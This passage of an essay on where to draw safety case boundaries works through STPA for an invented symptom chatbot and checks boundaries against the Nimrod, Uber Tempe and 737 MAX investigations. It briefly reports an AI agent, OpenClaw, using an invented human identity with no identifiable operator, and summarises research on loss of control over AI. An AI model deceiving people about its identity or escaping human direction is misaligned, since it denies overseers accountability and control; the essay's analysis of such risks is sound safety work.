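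Finally, a narrow boundary makes it harder to shift attention away from the technical system. Kroll and colleagues recall that the American car industry used to describe safety in terms of the "three E's" of engineering, education and enforcement. Education and enforcement were about drivers, and engineering meant the design of roads. This picture of safety was wide and sociotechnical, but it left out the car. Nader's book drew attention to the car itself, including the "second collision", in which occupants hit the inside of the car. Seatbelts make this collision less harmful. Kroll and colleagues use this history to support the wide view, but it supports the control test at least as well. Manufacturers controlled the design of their cars, so the control test, applied honestly, would have included it from the start.

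### The case for a wide boundary

The main argument for a wide boundary is that safety is an emergent property, which means that it arises from how parts interact and that nobody can read it off the parts one by one. Weight is different. An engineer can weigh the parts of an aircraft separately and add up the results. Leveson and Thomas list the conditions under which this sort of part-by-part analysis works:

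- The parts operate independently.
- Each part behaves the same alone as it does within the whole.
- There are no feedback loops or other indirect effects.
- An analyst can examine interactions in pairs and then combine the results.

A symptom chatbot violates at least two of these conditions. The model may respond differently to a doctor's clearly worded test question than to a frightened man's message. There is also a feedback loop, because a reassuring first reply may lead him to stop before he mentions his neck.

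Leveson and Thomas give an example from a flight simulator at the University of Graz in Austria. Its pedals often broke, even though they were the same as those in the real aircraft. The simulator's software left out the slight dip of an aircraft's nose as it comes to a stop, so pilots, lacking that cue, braked harder and for longer. Without knowing this, the university could have blamed the pilots, retrained them or bought stronger pedals. An engineer who inspected only the pedals would not have found the cause.

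Some losses happen even though every part works as specified. The Mars Polar Lander's software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface because the leg sensors gave a false signal. Engineers knew to expect this signal but had left it out of the software's requirements.

These examples show that testing the parts separately is not enough, but they don't show how wide the boundary should be. The simulator's boundary had to include the pilots and the software, but it did not have to include the aviation regulator. The lander's software and sensors would both fit inside a technical boundary. Leveson and Thomas say that emergent properties require attention to "all their technical and social aspects", which is a broader claim than their examples support.

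An author who wants to include an organisation within the boundary has to show that its decisions contribute to losses. Kroll and colleagues offer evidence from one disaster after another in which they find the same pressures, including rewards for speed, constant rushing and managers who do not want bad news. This is good evidence that management can cause accidents. It is a poor guide to how often that happens, because most of their cases are disasters and many organisations with the same pressures have had none.

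### How well each side can reply

Someone who accepts all this can still prefer a narrow boundary and propose that each team write a specification of what its part sends to the others, for everyone to rely on. Leveson and Thomas describe how this can fail, using an example from Gregg Bartley and Barbara Lingberg of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Computers on an aircraft share a signal that means "flaps extended" (flaps are movable surfaces on the wings). The signal could mean that the flaps have left the "up" position, that they have reached the next position, which may take another five to ten seconds, or only that the pilot has moved the lever. Engineers can switch from one meaning to another without changing the specification, and a different function that uses the signal may then go wrong. Bartley and Lingberg conclude that the experts on the receiving function have to assess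 such a change.

The same could happen to the chatbot if its label "urgent" meant "see a doctor today" and the health service read it as "within the hour". Written specifications are necessary, but someone also has to check how both teams apply them, and that person needs a wider boundary than either team's.

Supporters of a wide boundary can answer the objection about evidence fairly well. SUBSAFE's definition of evidence allows qualitative facts as long as someone can verify them. An auditor can verify whether staff read the conversations that the chatbot flagged overnight, or how long ambulances took last winter. Claims about a healthy safety culture are much harder to verify, and Kroll and colleagues warn that documentation can turn into an expensive ritual. They also warn that the more detailed an analysis is, the more easily people mistake passing it for being safe. People are especially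 likely to make that mistake with a wide safety case because it looks complete.

### Whether a wide boundary leaves nobody responsible

One objection to a wide boundary is that if it includes everything, no one is responsible. Leveson and Thomas write that "if everyone is responsible for safety, then nobody is," even though their own method includes whole organisations.

Political theorists call it the problem of many hands when so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies the idea to machine learning, where the work includes formulating a problem, training many models, choosing the one with the best score, and deploying and monitoring it. When several companies divide that work, they can create what *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes as a "nobody's fault" environment,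 in which each company can plausibly blame another and it is hard even to find out who has the power to put things right.

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) treat accountability as a relationship in which someone has to explain their conduct to a body, such as a regulator, that can impose consequences. Drawing on published research and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they argue that in some arrangements nobody can be held accountable in this way, and that more effort won't help until the arrangement changes. They turned their findings into 20 diagnostic questions and tried them on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, where they found 17 of the 20 conditions they were looking for. In one case, the agent used an invented human identity and nobody could identify its operator.

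This single system was chosen because it illustrated the problem well, so it is little evidence of how common such arrangements are. The symptom chatbot involves an identifiable company and a health service with a chief executive, so most of its accountability problems should be fixable.

A narrow boundary would not remove the risks that arise between people and companies, because the same people and companies would still be involved. Widder and Nafus (2023), cited in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), found in interviews that engineers who build AI from separate modules may accept responsibility only for the parts they control directly and ignore harm elsewhere. Each company can then have a tidy safety case while nobody takes responsibility for the risks between companies. The blame often falls on whoever is nearest to the harm. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot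 that recommends an unsuitable medicine, where the nurse who was supposed to check the recommendation takes the blame. Ryan and colleagues call a person in that position a "liability sink".

The better remedy is to say who is responsible for what. Ryan and colleagues write each responsibility in a standard form, in which a named actor is responsible for a particular decision, action or omission. They distinguish having a duty from causing an outcome, deserving blame for it and being legally liable. An analyst then goes through the list looking for faults, such as duties that nobody has, duties that two people have, or duties that nobody has communicated. For the chatbot, part of the list might be:

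- The company's clinical lead decides when the chatbot should recommend an ambulance.
- The health service's operations manager tells the clinical lead when ambulance waits exceed an hour.
- Somebody tells the health service when the model maker changes the model.

The "somebody" in the last line is a gap that the organisations can fill before launch. Ryan and colleagues tried their method on a fatal collision with a self-driving car and on an AI tool that predicts complications of diabetes. These trials show that the method can reveal gaps, but they don't yet show that it prevents accidents. The researchers recommend modelling the key responsibilities, because nobody could list every decision.

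A wide boundary need not dilute responsibility if each claim has an owner with the power to act on it. Kroll and colleagues report that organisations with strong safety records spread safety duties widely but make clear who is responsible for each decision. Sometimes no suitable owner will accept a claim. For example, if the health service declines responsibility for ambulance capacity, the company cannot take it on instead, because it runs no ambulances. The safety case should then record that the claim has no owner, so that whoever approves the launch knows this.

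## Modelling people, organisations and regulators as a control structure

A list of responsibilities records who should do what, but not whether they have the information and power to do it. Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP, and the hazard analysis method built on it, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), help analysts look for both problems. Analysts describe a regulator or a company in the same terms as software, as something that acts on something else and receives information about the result. One analysis can therefore cover everything from the machine to the legislature.

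### Safety as the enforcement of constraints

Older models explain an accident as a chain of events that usually starts with a broken part or a human error. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) describes accidents that don't fit this pattern. In one of them, a computer at a chemical plant in England controlled a reactor's supply of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had instructions to make the computer leave every control as it was and sound an alarm if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant.

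The computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil just after it had added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water. It sounded the alarm and kept the water at a low rate. The reactor overheated and released its contents into the atmosphere.

The computer and the valves had all worked as specified, so more reliable parts would not have helped. Leveson attributes the accident to an unenforced constraint, a condition that must hold for the system to stay safe. Here, cooling water had to flow whenever catalyst did, so the software should always have opened the water valve first.

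Under STAMP, accidents happen when people and machines don't adequately enforce the safety constraints they are responsible for. The causes can include broken parts as well as flawed designs, procedures and management decisions. Leveson built on the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's model of the levels of society that manage risk, and developed STAMP further in her 2012 book, *Engineering a Safer World*.

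### The control loop

A control loop consists of a controller, the actions it takes, the process it controls and the feedback it gets. Leveson lists four conditions for control, taken from the systems theorist W. Ross Ashby. The controller must have a goal, be able to affect the process, have a model of the process and be able to find out what state the process is in. A thermostat's model may contain only a variable or two, while air traffic control requires a very complex one.

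Accidents often happen because the controller's model of the process no longer matches reality. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft's automatic brakes. During a skid, the wheels may briefly stop turning while the aircraft is still moving. If the software treats an accurate wheel speed reading of zero as proof that the aircraft has stopped, it will not brake, and the aircraft will keep rolling down the runway.

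The analysis also treats people and institutions as controllers. A person's process model is what they believe about the situation, and their training, procedures and experience serve as the control algorithm. A health service's process model might be a monthly report that its managers read.

Because a control structure describes people and machines in the same terms, analysts can compare designs that divide the work between them differently. In a 2016 study for General Motors, summarised by MIT, John Thomas and Megan France analysed four designs for automated parking. More automation reduced the impact of some of the driver's unsafe actions but introduced new ones, and the highly automated designs had 50% more unsafe actions to prevent overall. This higher count does not show that those designs would cause more accidents.

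A control structure describes people and machines in the same terms, but it doesn't assume that people behave like machines. An arrow from a manager to a worker means only that the manager can give the worker instructions. The worker may ignore them, and Leveson and Thomas point out that disobedience sometimes prevents a loss. Leveson cites studies of nuclear plant operators who changed their instructions for reasons that were sensible given their workload and the time they had. Workers can also put pressure on management without going on strike by following every rule. An analyst who finds that someone might act unsafely therefore has to work out why the action would seem reasonable to that person, rather than attribute it to "human error".

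Feedback can also mislead people. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators commanded a valve to move and wrongly believed it had, because engineers had wired the indicator to show that power had reached the valve, not that the valve had moved. A chatbot company could make the same mistake if it assumed that every user its chatbot told to call an ambulance had called one.

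### From the legislature to the machine

Leveson's general model has two hierarchies of control, one for developing a system and one for operating it, with legislatures at the top of both. Legislatures pass laws and learn how well those laws work from government reports, hearings and accidents. The next level contains regulators, industry associations, unions, insurers and courts, which influence companies through rules, standards and the threat of legal action. Company managers turn these into policies and budgets. Below them, the development hierarchy continues through project managers to the people who design, test and manufacture the system. The operation hierarchy continues through operations managers and human operators to automated controllers and the physical process.

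The hierarchies have to exchange information, because the organisation that designs a system often has no control over its use. The maker must tell operators what its safety analysis assumed about the setting, and operators must report problems back. In Leveson's example, the designers of heart pacemakers assumed that the patient would be an adult lying quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. Doctors later began to use pacemakers in children, so the assumption no longer held. The makers could revisit their analysis only if they knew about the change.

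Control is also weaker where organisations meet. Leveson describes a steel plant where a signal between the blast furnace and transport departments stopped working, and each department waited for the other to repair it. Jacques Leplat found that 67% of technical incidents with material damage in the steel industry happened in areas where different groups worked together, although those areas were only a small part of the total. A chatbot that depends on a model maker, a software company and a health service has several such areas.

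### Losses and hazards for the symptom chatbot

STPA has four steps: defining the losses and hazards, modelling the control structure, identifying unsafe control actions and working out how they could happen. The invented symptom chatbot can illustrate each step. Suppose a health service runs a telephone line for people with symptoms, sends some callers to a company's chatbot, and also runs the ambulances.

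The analyst begins with the losses. Kim (2025), in *Hazard Analysis of Health Information Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, puts loss of life or serious injury to the patient first. The chatbot's list could start the same way:

- **L-1:** A patient dies or suffers a serious injury.
- **L-2:** People stop trusting the health service's advice about when to seek care.

The analyst then lists the hazards and links each one to the losses it could cause:

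- **H-1:** A person with a medical emergency is not getting emergency care. [L-1, L-2]
- **H-2:** Ambulances are attending people who do not need them while others wait. [L-1, L-2]

Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and leaving out their causes. "The model invents a fact" and "the user ignores the warning" are possible causes of H-1. An analyst who listed either one as the hazard could easily overlook the other. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, so H-1 becomes "a person with an emergency must get emergency care".

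### The chatbot's control structure

In the second step, the analyst models who or what controls what, usually in a diagram with controllers above the things they control. A table can hold the same information. Each row here is one control loop.

| Controller | What it controls | Actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health regulator | The company | Approves the chatbot, demands changes, withdraws approval | Incident reports, test results |
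| Company | The chatbot | Releases updates, sets how readily the chatbot recommends an ambulance | Conversation logs, complaints |
| Health service | Callers to its telephone line | Sends some of them to the chatbot | Hospital records of missed emergencies |
| Surrounding software | The language model | Gives standing instructions, blocks or changes replies | The model's draft replies |
| Chatbot | The user | Asks questions, gives advice | The user's answers |
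| User | Their own care | Calls an ambulance, visits a clinic, waits | Symptoms, what clinicians tell them |

Leveson argues that software that helps people make decisions controls the process indirectly, needs a model of it and can contribute to an accident. Her example is an aircraft collision-avoidance system that advises pilots, who may or may not follow the advice. The company might object that its chatbot controls nobody because it only provides information and the user decides, but Leveson rejects this argument for such software.

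Another analyst might put the user above the chatbot, since the user starts the conversation and can end it. Leveson and Thomas say that such choices seldom affect the results much. An analyst who treats the chatbot's advice as feedback to the user will still identify missing or late advice in the fourth step as a reason the user might act unsafely.

In the table, the company decides how readily the chatbot recommends an ambulance, but the health service receives the hospital records that would show whether the chatbot recommends one often enough. The company therefore controls the recommendations without this feedback. Leveson and Thomas note that simply drawing a control structure can make flaws like this obvious. The two organisations could fix this one by agreeing to share the records, subject to patients' privacy.

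The table also lacks a controller for the health service. A real health service would probably answer to a government department, and the analyst should find out whether anyone there checks how the service uses the chatbot.

### Unsafe control actions

The third step is to ask when each control action would lead to a hazard. An action can be unsafe because the controller does not give it, gives it in the wrong circumstances, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or gives it for too short or too long a time. The last case applies only to actions that continue over time.

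The next table covers one action by the chatbot and one by the health service. The chatbot shows a message that advises the user to call an ambulance and stays on the screen. The health service sends a share of its callers to the chatbot.

| Type | Chatbot: advise the user to call an ambulance | Health service: send callers to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | **C1:** The chatbot does not give the advice when the user has a bleed on the brain. [H-1] | **S1:** The service sends nobody to the chatbot when its line is so busy that callers with emergencies cannot get through. [H-1] |
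| Given | **C2:** The chatbot gives the advice when the user has a minor illness. [H-2] | **S2:** The service sends callers who cannot read the chatbot's language. [H-1] |
| Wrong time or order | **C3:** The chatbot gives the advice only after a long series of questions when the user is having a heart attack. [H-1] | **S3:** The service sends a larger share of callers before data on missed emergencies among the first group have come back. [H-1] |
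| Wrong duration | **C4:** The chatbot removes the message when the user types something else, before the user has called. [H-1] | **S4:** The service keeps sending callers after data show that an update has made the chatbot miss more emergencies. [H-1] |

The circumstances are essential because an action that was always unsafe would not belong in the design. Leveson and Thomas insist that the circumstances describe the real state of the world, not what the controller believes. C1 therefore refers to a user who *has* a bleed on the brain, whether or not the user has mentioned every symptom. The man who typed "bad headache since lunch" and left out his stiff neck therefore received an unsafe control action, even though the reply suited what he had typed.

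An entry stays in the table even if a safeguard already exists. A nurse monitoring the conversations might catch the man's case, but she might also be busy, and the company would still want the chatbot to get it right. The analyst inverts each entry to get a constraint on the controller. S3, for example, becomes a rule that the health service must not increase the share of callers until it has the data on the previous group.

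### How the unsafe actions could happen

In the fourth step, the analyst works backwards from each unsafe action to explain how it could happen. The explanation usually involves the controller's model of the process, the feedback that informs that model, or how the controller makes decisions.

For C1, the chatbot might have no information about the stiff neck because it never asked, or because it asked in words the man did not understand. He might also have mentioned his neck early in a long conversation, and the software then removed the start of the conversation to save space. These causes need different remedies, and a test that gave the model a complete list of symptoms would not reveal any of them.

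An analyst also has to consider safe actions that have no effect. Suppose the chatbot correctly tells a woman to call an ambulance. She may think the message is a standard disclaimer, or her phone may run out of power. The company's log would record correct advice in both cases.

S3 requires an explanation of why sensible managers would send more callers to a chatbot before they knew how well it worked. Suppose they review the arrangement every month, but hospital records take three months to arrive because staff have to confirm each diagnosis and match it to a caller. At the first review, the managers' report shows shorter telephone queues and zero missed emergencies, although the number of missed emergencies is still unknown. Leveson and Thomas warn that a controller may assume a default value when feedback has not arrived, as the managers do here.

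The managers can estimate how many callers will have a missed emergency before the first results arrive. If the service sends *N* callers a week to the chatbot, the chatbot misses an emergency in a fraction *m* of them, and the data take *d* weeks to come back, the number is about *N* × *m* × *d*. Tripling *N* after a month triples the weekly number of missed emergencies for the rest of the wait. The managers do not know *m*, but they control *N* and could probably shorten *d*, for example by telephoning a sample of callers the next day.

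The analyst should also ask why the managers were in a hurry. A government target for answering calls might reward them for short queues, while nobody rewards them for waiting for data. In that case, the health service cannot fully solve the problem on its own, because whoever set the target has to change it.

### What disappears when the boundary encloses only the model

If the company drew the system boundary around the language model, the analysis would exclude all six loops, because each has at least one part outside that boundary. Five involve people or organisations, and in the sixth the controller is the surrounding software. Testers could imitate the conversation between chatbot and user with scripted answers, but a real user, unlike a script, can get frightened, misread a question or give up.

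Five of the eight unsafe control actions would also disappear. S1 to S4 are decisions by the health service, and C4 is a fault in the software that displays the message. C1, C2 and C3 would remain only as statements about text. C1, for example, would become "the model does not recommend an ambulance when the text describes signs of a bleed on the brain". The man's conversation would pass this test because his text did not describe any such signs.

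Extending the boundary to the technical system would restore C4 and the loop between the surrounding software and the model. Including the user would restore two more loops and the original meaning of C1. The health service's four unsafe actions would return only if the boundary included organisations. The company cannot prevent those actions alone, so under the control test they might not belong in its safety case. They still have to appear in someone's safety case, and the company needs to know about them, because a chatbot that is safe for a small group of callers may not be safe for everyone the service sends to it.

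### What researchers have found with STPA

Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, used STPA to analyse health IT at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large health system for former members of the armed forces. They examined software that supports clinicians' decisions, together with the management and oversight around it. According to MIT's summary, they identified seven factors behind recurring weaknesses:

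- unused or delayed feedback
- monitoring that reacts to problems after they occur
- limited resources
- inadequate oversight
- competing priorities
- a lack of ownership of clinical rules
- too little learning from past events

None of these is a software fault, although software faults matter in the department too. A separate MIT report on its new electronic records system found a 39% defect rate in the system's clinical data dictionary. Leveson and Thomas both co-wrote the STPA analysis, so it shows what the method can find when experts apply it. Its recommendations include new oversight roles and more active monitoring. The best test of the analysis would be whether patients come to less harm once the department adopts these recommendations.

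A 2024 MIT study examined home medical testing, which is closer to the chatbot's situation. The researchers interviewed people involved in testing and then applied STPA. They found that organisations collected home test results inconsistently and made little use of them, which made it harder for regulators to monitor how well the tests worked. People testing at home do not have the staff and records that an inspector can check in a laboratory. A chatbot company should expect the same difficulty finding out what people did after using its chatbot.

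In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) brought outsiders into the analysis of Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The city describes the tool in its public register of algorithms. The study had eight participants from the municipality, ombudsman offices and civil society organisations. Six of them each marked up a draft map of the system with what they thought was missing, and the researchers combined the six maps and used the result for an STPA.

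The register stresses that a caseworker makes the final decision. A participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that the register does not describe the conditions caseworkers work under, such as time pressure, when they decide. The researchers developed this into a scenario in which a caseworker accepts a wrong recommendation based on outdated records and a citizen loses benefits. In another scenario, staff handle complaints one at a time, so nobody notices that the tool keeps making the same mistake. The city had written in its own assessment of the tool's effects on rights that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

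These scenarios are hypothetical, and the researchers found no evidence in that assessment that the tool had violated anyone's rights. In the study, people with different jobs noticed different gaps. Municipal staff added the politicians who commission the tool, while civil society staff added routes for complaints. The workshops included no caseworkers, developers or benefit applicants, who would probably have added more.

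Researchers have also applied STAMP to loss of control over AI, which the EU's code of practice defines as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts about how AI could cause each part of a control loop to go wrong, and applies them to an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. An AI system can be the controller in one loop and the thing under control in another, so an analyst may have to examine it in both roles.

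Barrett and colleagues consider only a simple control loop in operation. They do not fully address systems with several AI agents, AI that improves itself or situations with no single controller. These gaps matter because they include some of the cases that most worry people concerned about loss of control. The framework is more immediately useful to an organisation that already knows which AI system it is supervising and who should do the supervising.

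### How STPA compares with older methods

The 2018 handbook by Leveson and Thomas claims that in every comparison, analysts using STPA found all the causes of accidents that older methods had found, and many more, at much lower cost. Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) is more cautious about comparing STPA with HAZOP, the method that chemical plants commonly use. A HAZOP team looks for ways conditions could deviate from the design, such as "no flow" in a pipe. Leveson writes that there have been very few scientific comparisons of the two methods, and that many published ones used simple examples or inexperienced STPA teams.

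She considers a 2022 study of a fertilizer plant the best of them. Before the plant opened, an experienced team carried out a HAZOP on its system for removing carbon dioxide and recommended 436 actions. A hydrogen fire later exposed flaws in the design. A second team then applied STPA without knowing about the fire, using only information available before the plant opened. Both teams found physical problems such as blocked valves. Only the STPA team found that the design lacked a function to cut off a gas supply when another part of the plant shut down, which had contributed to the fire. The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team and had less than half the time.

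This result is impressive, particularly because the researchers could check it against a real incident. But it concerns one system at one plant, and the researchers chose a plant where HAZOP had already missed something. A fairer test would also include plants that had used STPA and then had an accident. Thomas also co-wrote the study.

According to MIT's summary of a 2021 project, staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned STPA and used it to find real flaws in control systems that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. The staff concluded that STPA was a suitable complement to the commission's existing work. Thomas co-wrote the report too, but the staff had less reason than he did to favour STPA, and their conclusion is more modest than the handbook's.

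The fertilizer study's most relevant result for a safety case is that the HAZOP team overlooked problems such as missing feedback, conflicting commands from different controllers and untested assumptions about how operators would behave. A safety case author would expect to find such problems after moving the boundary outwards from the equipment. The study does not show that STPA works equally well on regulators and governments, where an analyst's findings are much harder to check against what happened.

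### Labour, probability and completeness

An STPA of a large organisation can take a great deal of work. If each of the chatbot's six controllers had three actions, the analyst would have to check 18 actions against four types of unsafe action, which makes 72 questions. Many would have different answers in different circumstances, and each answer would need its own explanations. For a 2023 study of how American laboratories exchange data, MIT researchers interviewed 50 people and identified hundreds of unsafe actions and possible causes. De Troya and colleagues asked their participants to help only with the map, because the whole method was so complex.

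The fertilizer study suggests that STPA need not take longer than the alternatives. Analysts can also start with a few broad controllers, such as "the company", and add detail where they find problems. For the chatbot, the table of six loops took little effort and already showed that the hospital data were going to the wrong place. A small company that cannot afford the full analysis could still draw up the table.

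A more serious objection is that STPA does not produce probabilities. Leveson defines risk by how well controls can enforce the constraints, rather than by the likelihood and severity of failures. She argues that probability calculations suit parts that wear out at random, whereas software does the same unsafe thing whenever the same conditions arise, and people act for reasons. STPA is also a worst-case method, so an analyst includes even unlikely unsafe actions.

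But a safety case claims that a system is *acceptably* safe, and the chatbot shows why that requires numbers. Inverting C1 and C2 gives two constraints: the chatbot must recommend an ambulance for every emergency and must never recommend one for a minor illness. No chatbot can satisfy both, because a serious illness and a minor one can begin with the same symptoms. Let *p* be the probability that a user with certain symptoms has an emergency, *M* the harm from missing it and *F* the harm from sending an unnecessary ambulance. Recommending an ambulance does less harm on average when

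*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing an emergency were 99 times as harmful as sending an unnecessary ambulance, the chatbot should recommend an ambulance whenever the probability of an emergency was above 1%. Analysts can use STPA to identify that both errors matter and that the company lacks the data to balance them, but STPA cannot provide the probability of an emergency or the harm of each error. Leveson and Thomas's examples leave similar gaps, such as a constraint that the brakes must engage within "TBD seconds" of landing.

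Leveson is right that an engineer can calculate how often a valve will stick, but nobody can calculate in the same way how often people will misread a message. Researchers can still measure this by giving the chatbot to a large group of people and counting the misreadings. Safety case developers should use STPA to decide what to measure, then get the numbers from trials and records.

An analyst also cannot prove that the analysis is complete. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe action "provably complete", but this applies only to the categories. De Troya and colleagues list nine types, including actions of the wrong size, which Leveson and Thomas would treat as a subtype of giving an unsafe action. With either list, analysts have to think of the circumstances that make an action unsafe. An analyst who has never met a user with poor eyesight may fill in the whole table and still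 miss that the text is too small for that user to read. Analysts can also examine only the controllers that somebody has included in the control structure. A safety case can fairly cite STPA as evidence of a systematic search for hazards, but not as evidence that the search found them all.

### Lobbying and contested authority

Control structures suit organisations with clear authority, such as an airline or a navy, better than they suit politics. In Leveson's general model, lobbying is feedback that travels up to the legislature, along with government reports and news of accidents. Some lobbying does work like this, for example when patients' groups tell a minister that ambulances are arriving late.

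Other lobbying is an attempt to change what the controller wants. Suppose the chatbot company persuades the regulator to let it report missed emergencies once a year instead of once a month. An analyst who treats the lobbying as feedback will check whether the company's message was missing, late or inaccurate, but a prompt and accurate message could still lead to a weaker rule.

Leveson and Thomas would probably not call the company a controller here, because they associate control with authority and supervision as well as with pursuing a goal. It would still make sense to add the company's lobbying to the table as an action and ask when it could lead to a hazard. For example, the company might ask for less frequent reporting when hospitals are already slow to identify missed emergencies. The regulator could then require any request for looser reporting to include the latest hospital data.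 Including lobbying stretches the idea of a hierarchy, but Leveson and Thomas already allow controllers to share a process, bypass one another and exchange information with others at the same level.

The Dutch study shows other relationships that are hard to draw. The civil society organisations had no formal authority over the city, but they could influence people who did. The ombudsmen supervised the city's administration while reporting to its council. Ombudsman staff added the least to the maps and doubted that mapping suited their work, which starts with the person who has a problem. One said that the contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

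De Troya and colleagues conclude that deciding what to include in such a map is political. People may also disagree about who is in charge. The chatbot company and the health service might each say that the other is responsible for checking on callers afterwards. If an analyst draws a single arrow, the map will show one of them as responsible even though they still disagree. It would be safer to draw both versions, mark the disagreement as a possible cause of H-1 and ask the two organisations to resolve it before the first caller reaches the chatbot.

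## Checking the boundary against accident investigations

An author can test a proposed safety case boundary against past accidents. The author takes an official report on an accident in a comparable system, lists the causes the investigators found, and checks which ones the boundary would have included. If most fall outside, the boundary needs a strong justification.

### Rasmussen's levels and the AcciMap

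A common way to sort the causes is by the levels of society that the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen described in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). Government is at the top, then regulators and industry associations, then companies, then managers and staff, with the dangerous physical process at the bottom. Leveson later used these levels in developing STAMP and arranged them in much the same way.

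Rasmussen arrived at these levels using much the same test. His group began by designing control systems for hazardous industrial plants. When they compared their results with accident records, they found they also had to study the operators, then the people who planned the operators' work, and eventually managers and legislators.

An AcciMap is a diagram that places each factor that contributed to an accident at its level of the system and connects the factors with arrows. The analyst starts near the bottom with the critical event, such as a driver losing control of a dangerous cargo, and works upwards by asking what made each factor possible. Rasmussen's example is a truck that went off the road and spilled oil into a drinking water supply. The map includes snow, the truck's speed, the haulage company's schedules, the budget for road maintenance, the rules on moving dangerous goods and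 national transport policy.

According to Rasmussen, such accidents happen because people at every level are under pressure to save money and effort, so their work drifts towards the limit of what is safe. They often can't see how close they are to that limit, because where it lies for one person depends on what others have done. Before a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge, separate decisions about its design, cargo, passenger numbers and timetable had each made sense to the people who made them.

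On an AcciMap, only the equipment at the bottom and the purely physical events just above it fall inside a technical boundary.

### Nimrod XV230, an aircraft with a safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling, collected in a bay near a fuel tank and touched a hot duct. A military board of inquiry identified the likely physical causes, and the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave then examined the broader issues in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The table sorts ten of his main findings, taken from the executive summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

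| Level | Findings |
|---|---|
| Government policy and budgets | 1. Spending cuts and constant reorganisation distracted the Ministry of Defence from safety.<br>2. Delays to a replacement aircraft kept XV230 in service. |
| Companies and ministry teams | 3. BAE Systems, which wrote most of the safety case, left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified".<br>4. The ministry's Nimrod team did not check this work and rated the fire risk "tolerable".<br>5. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE's reports.<br>6. Nobody acted properly on a ruptured duct in another Nimrod in 2004.<br>7. People involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. |
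| Equipment | 8. The manufacturer fitted a hot air duct in about 1969.<br>9. Engineers added a further system with its own hot duct in about 1979.<br>10. A refuelling modification in about 1989 provided a way for fuel to escape. |

Three of the ten findings fall inside a technical boundary and seven fall outside. The Nimrod accident is still weak evidence for a wide boundary, because a technical one would have been enough if people had done the work within it carefully. BAE had listed the hot duct that started the fire as hazard H73 in the safety case but had not properly assessed it. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risks and prevented the loss.

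Extending the safety case to cover the organisations might not have helped either. The same people would have written the extra chapters, and a company that left hazards open without telling its customer was unlikely to report its own shortcuts. A competent outsider needed to read the Nimrod documents. QinetiQ was supposed to do that, so the accident is better evidence for independent review than for a particular boundary.

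The 30 years of flying were also less reassuring than they seemed. The refuelling modification dated from about 1989, so when work on the safety case began in 2001, the Nimrod had flown with it for only about 12 years.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

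The car was travelling at 45 mph when its sensors first detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before the impact and about 107 metres away. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software did not use her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk.

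The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm. If its maximum braking of 0.71 g could no longer prevent a crash, it was programmed to leave the emergency to the human operator. From 45 mph, braking at 0.71 g takes about 29 metres, so the car could easily have stopped if the software had correctly identified what it first detected. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

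The NTSB identified six causes:

- The operator did not watch the road, which was the probable cause.
- Uber's procedures for assessing risk were inadequate.
- Uber did not supervise its operators effectively.
- Uber did too little about the tendency of people to stop paying attention when a machine is doing the work.
- The pedestrian, whom drugs had probably impaired, crossed outside a crosswalk.
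- Arizona's transport department did not oversee testing adequately.

All six fall outside a technical boundary, but the technology also mattered. The NTSB also listed 19 findings, about five of which concern the car's equipment and software or the company's management of their limitations. One is that Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference, without fully replacing what it could do. Volvo's simulations suggested that the standard car might have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

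An analyst with a technical boundary could therefore have found several serious flaws, but not that the operator, who was the backup for those flaws, was an unreliable one. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had a camera pointing at the operator but rarely checked the recordings. A safety case for the car alone would probably have listed "the operator is watching the road" as an assumption, which Uber could have tested with the recordings it already had.

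### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, a faulty reading from a left-side sensor activated software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the new model's larger engines tended to pitch the nose up in some conditions. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes.

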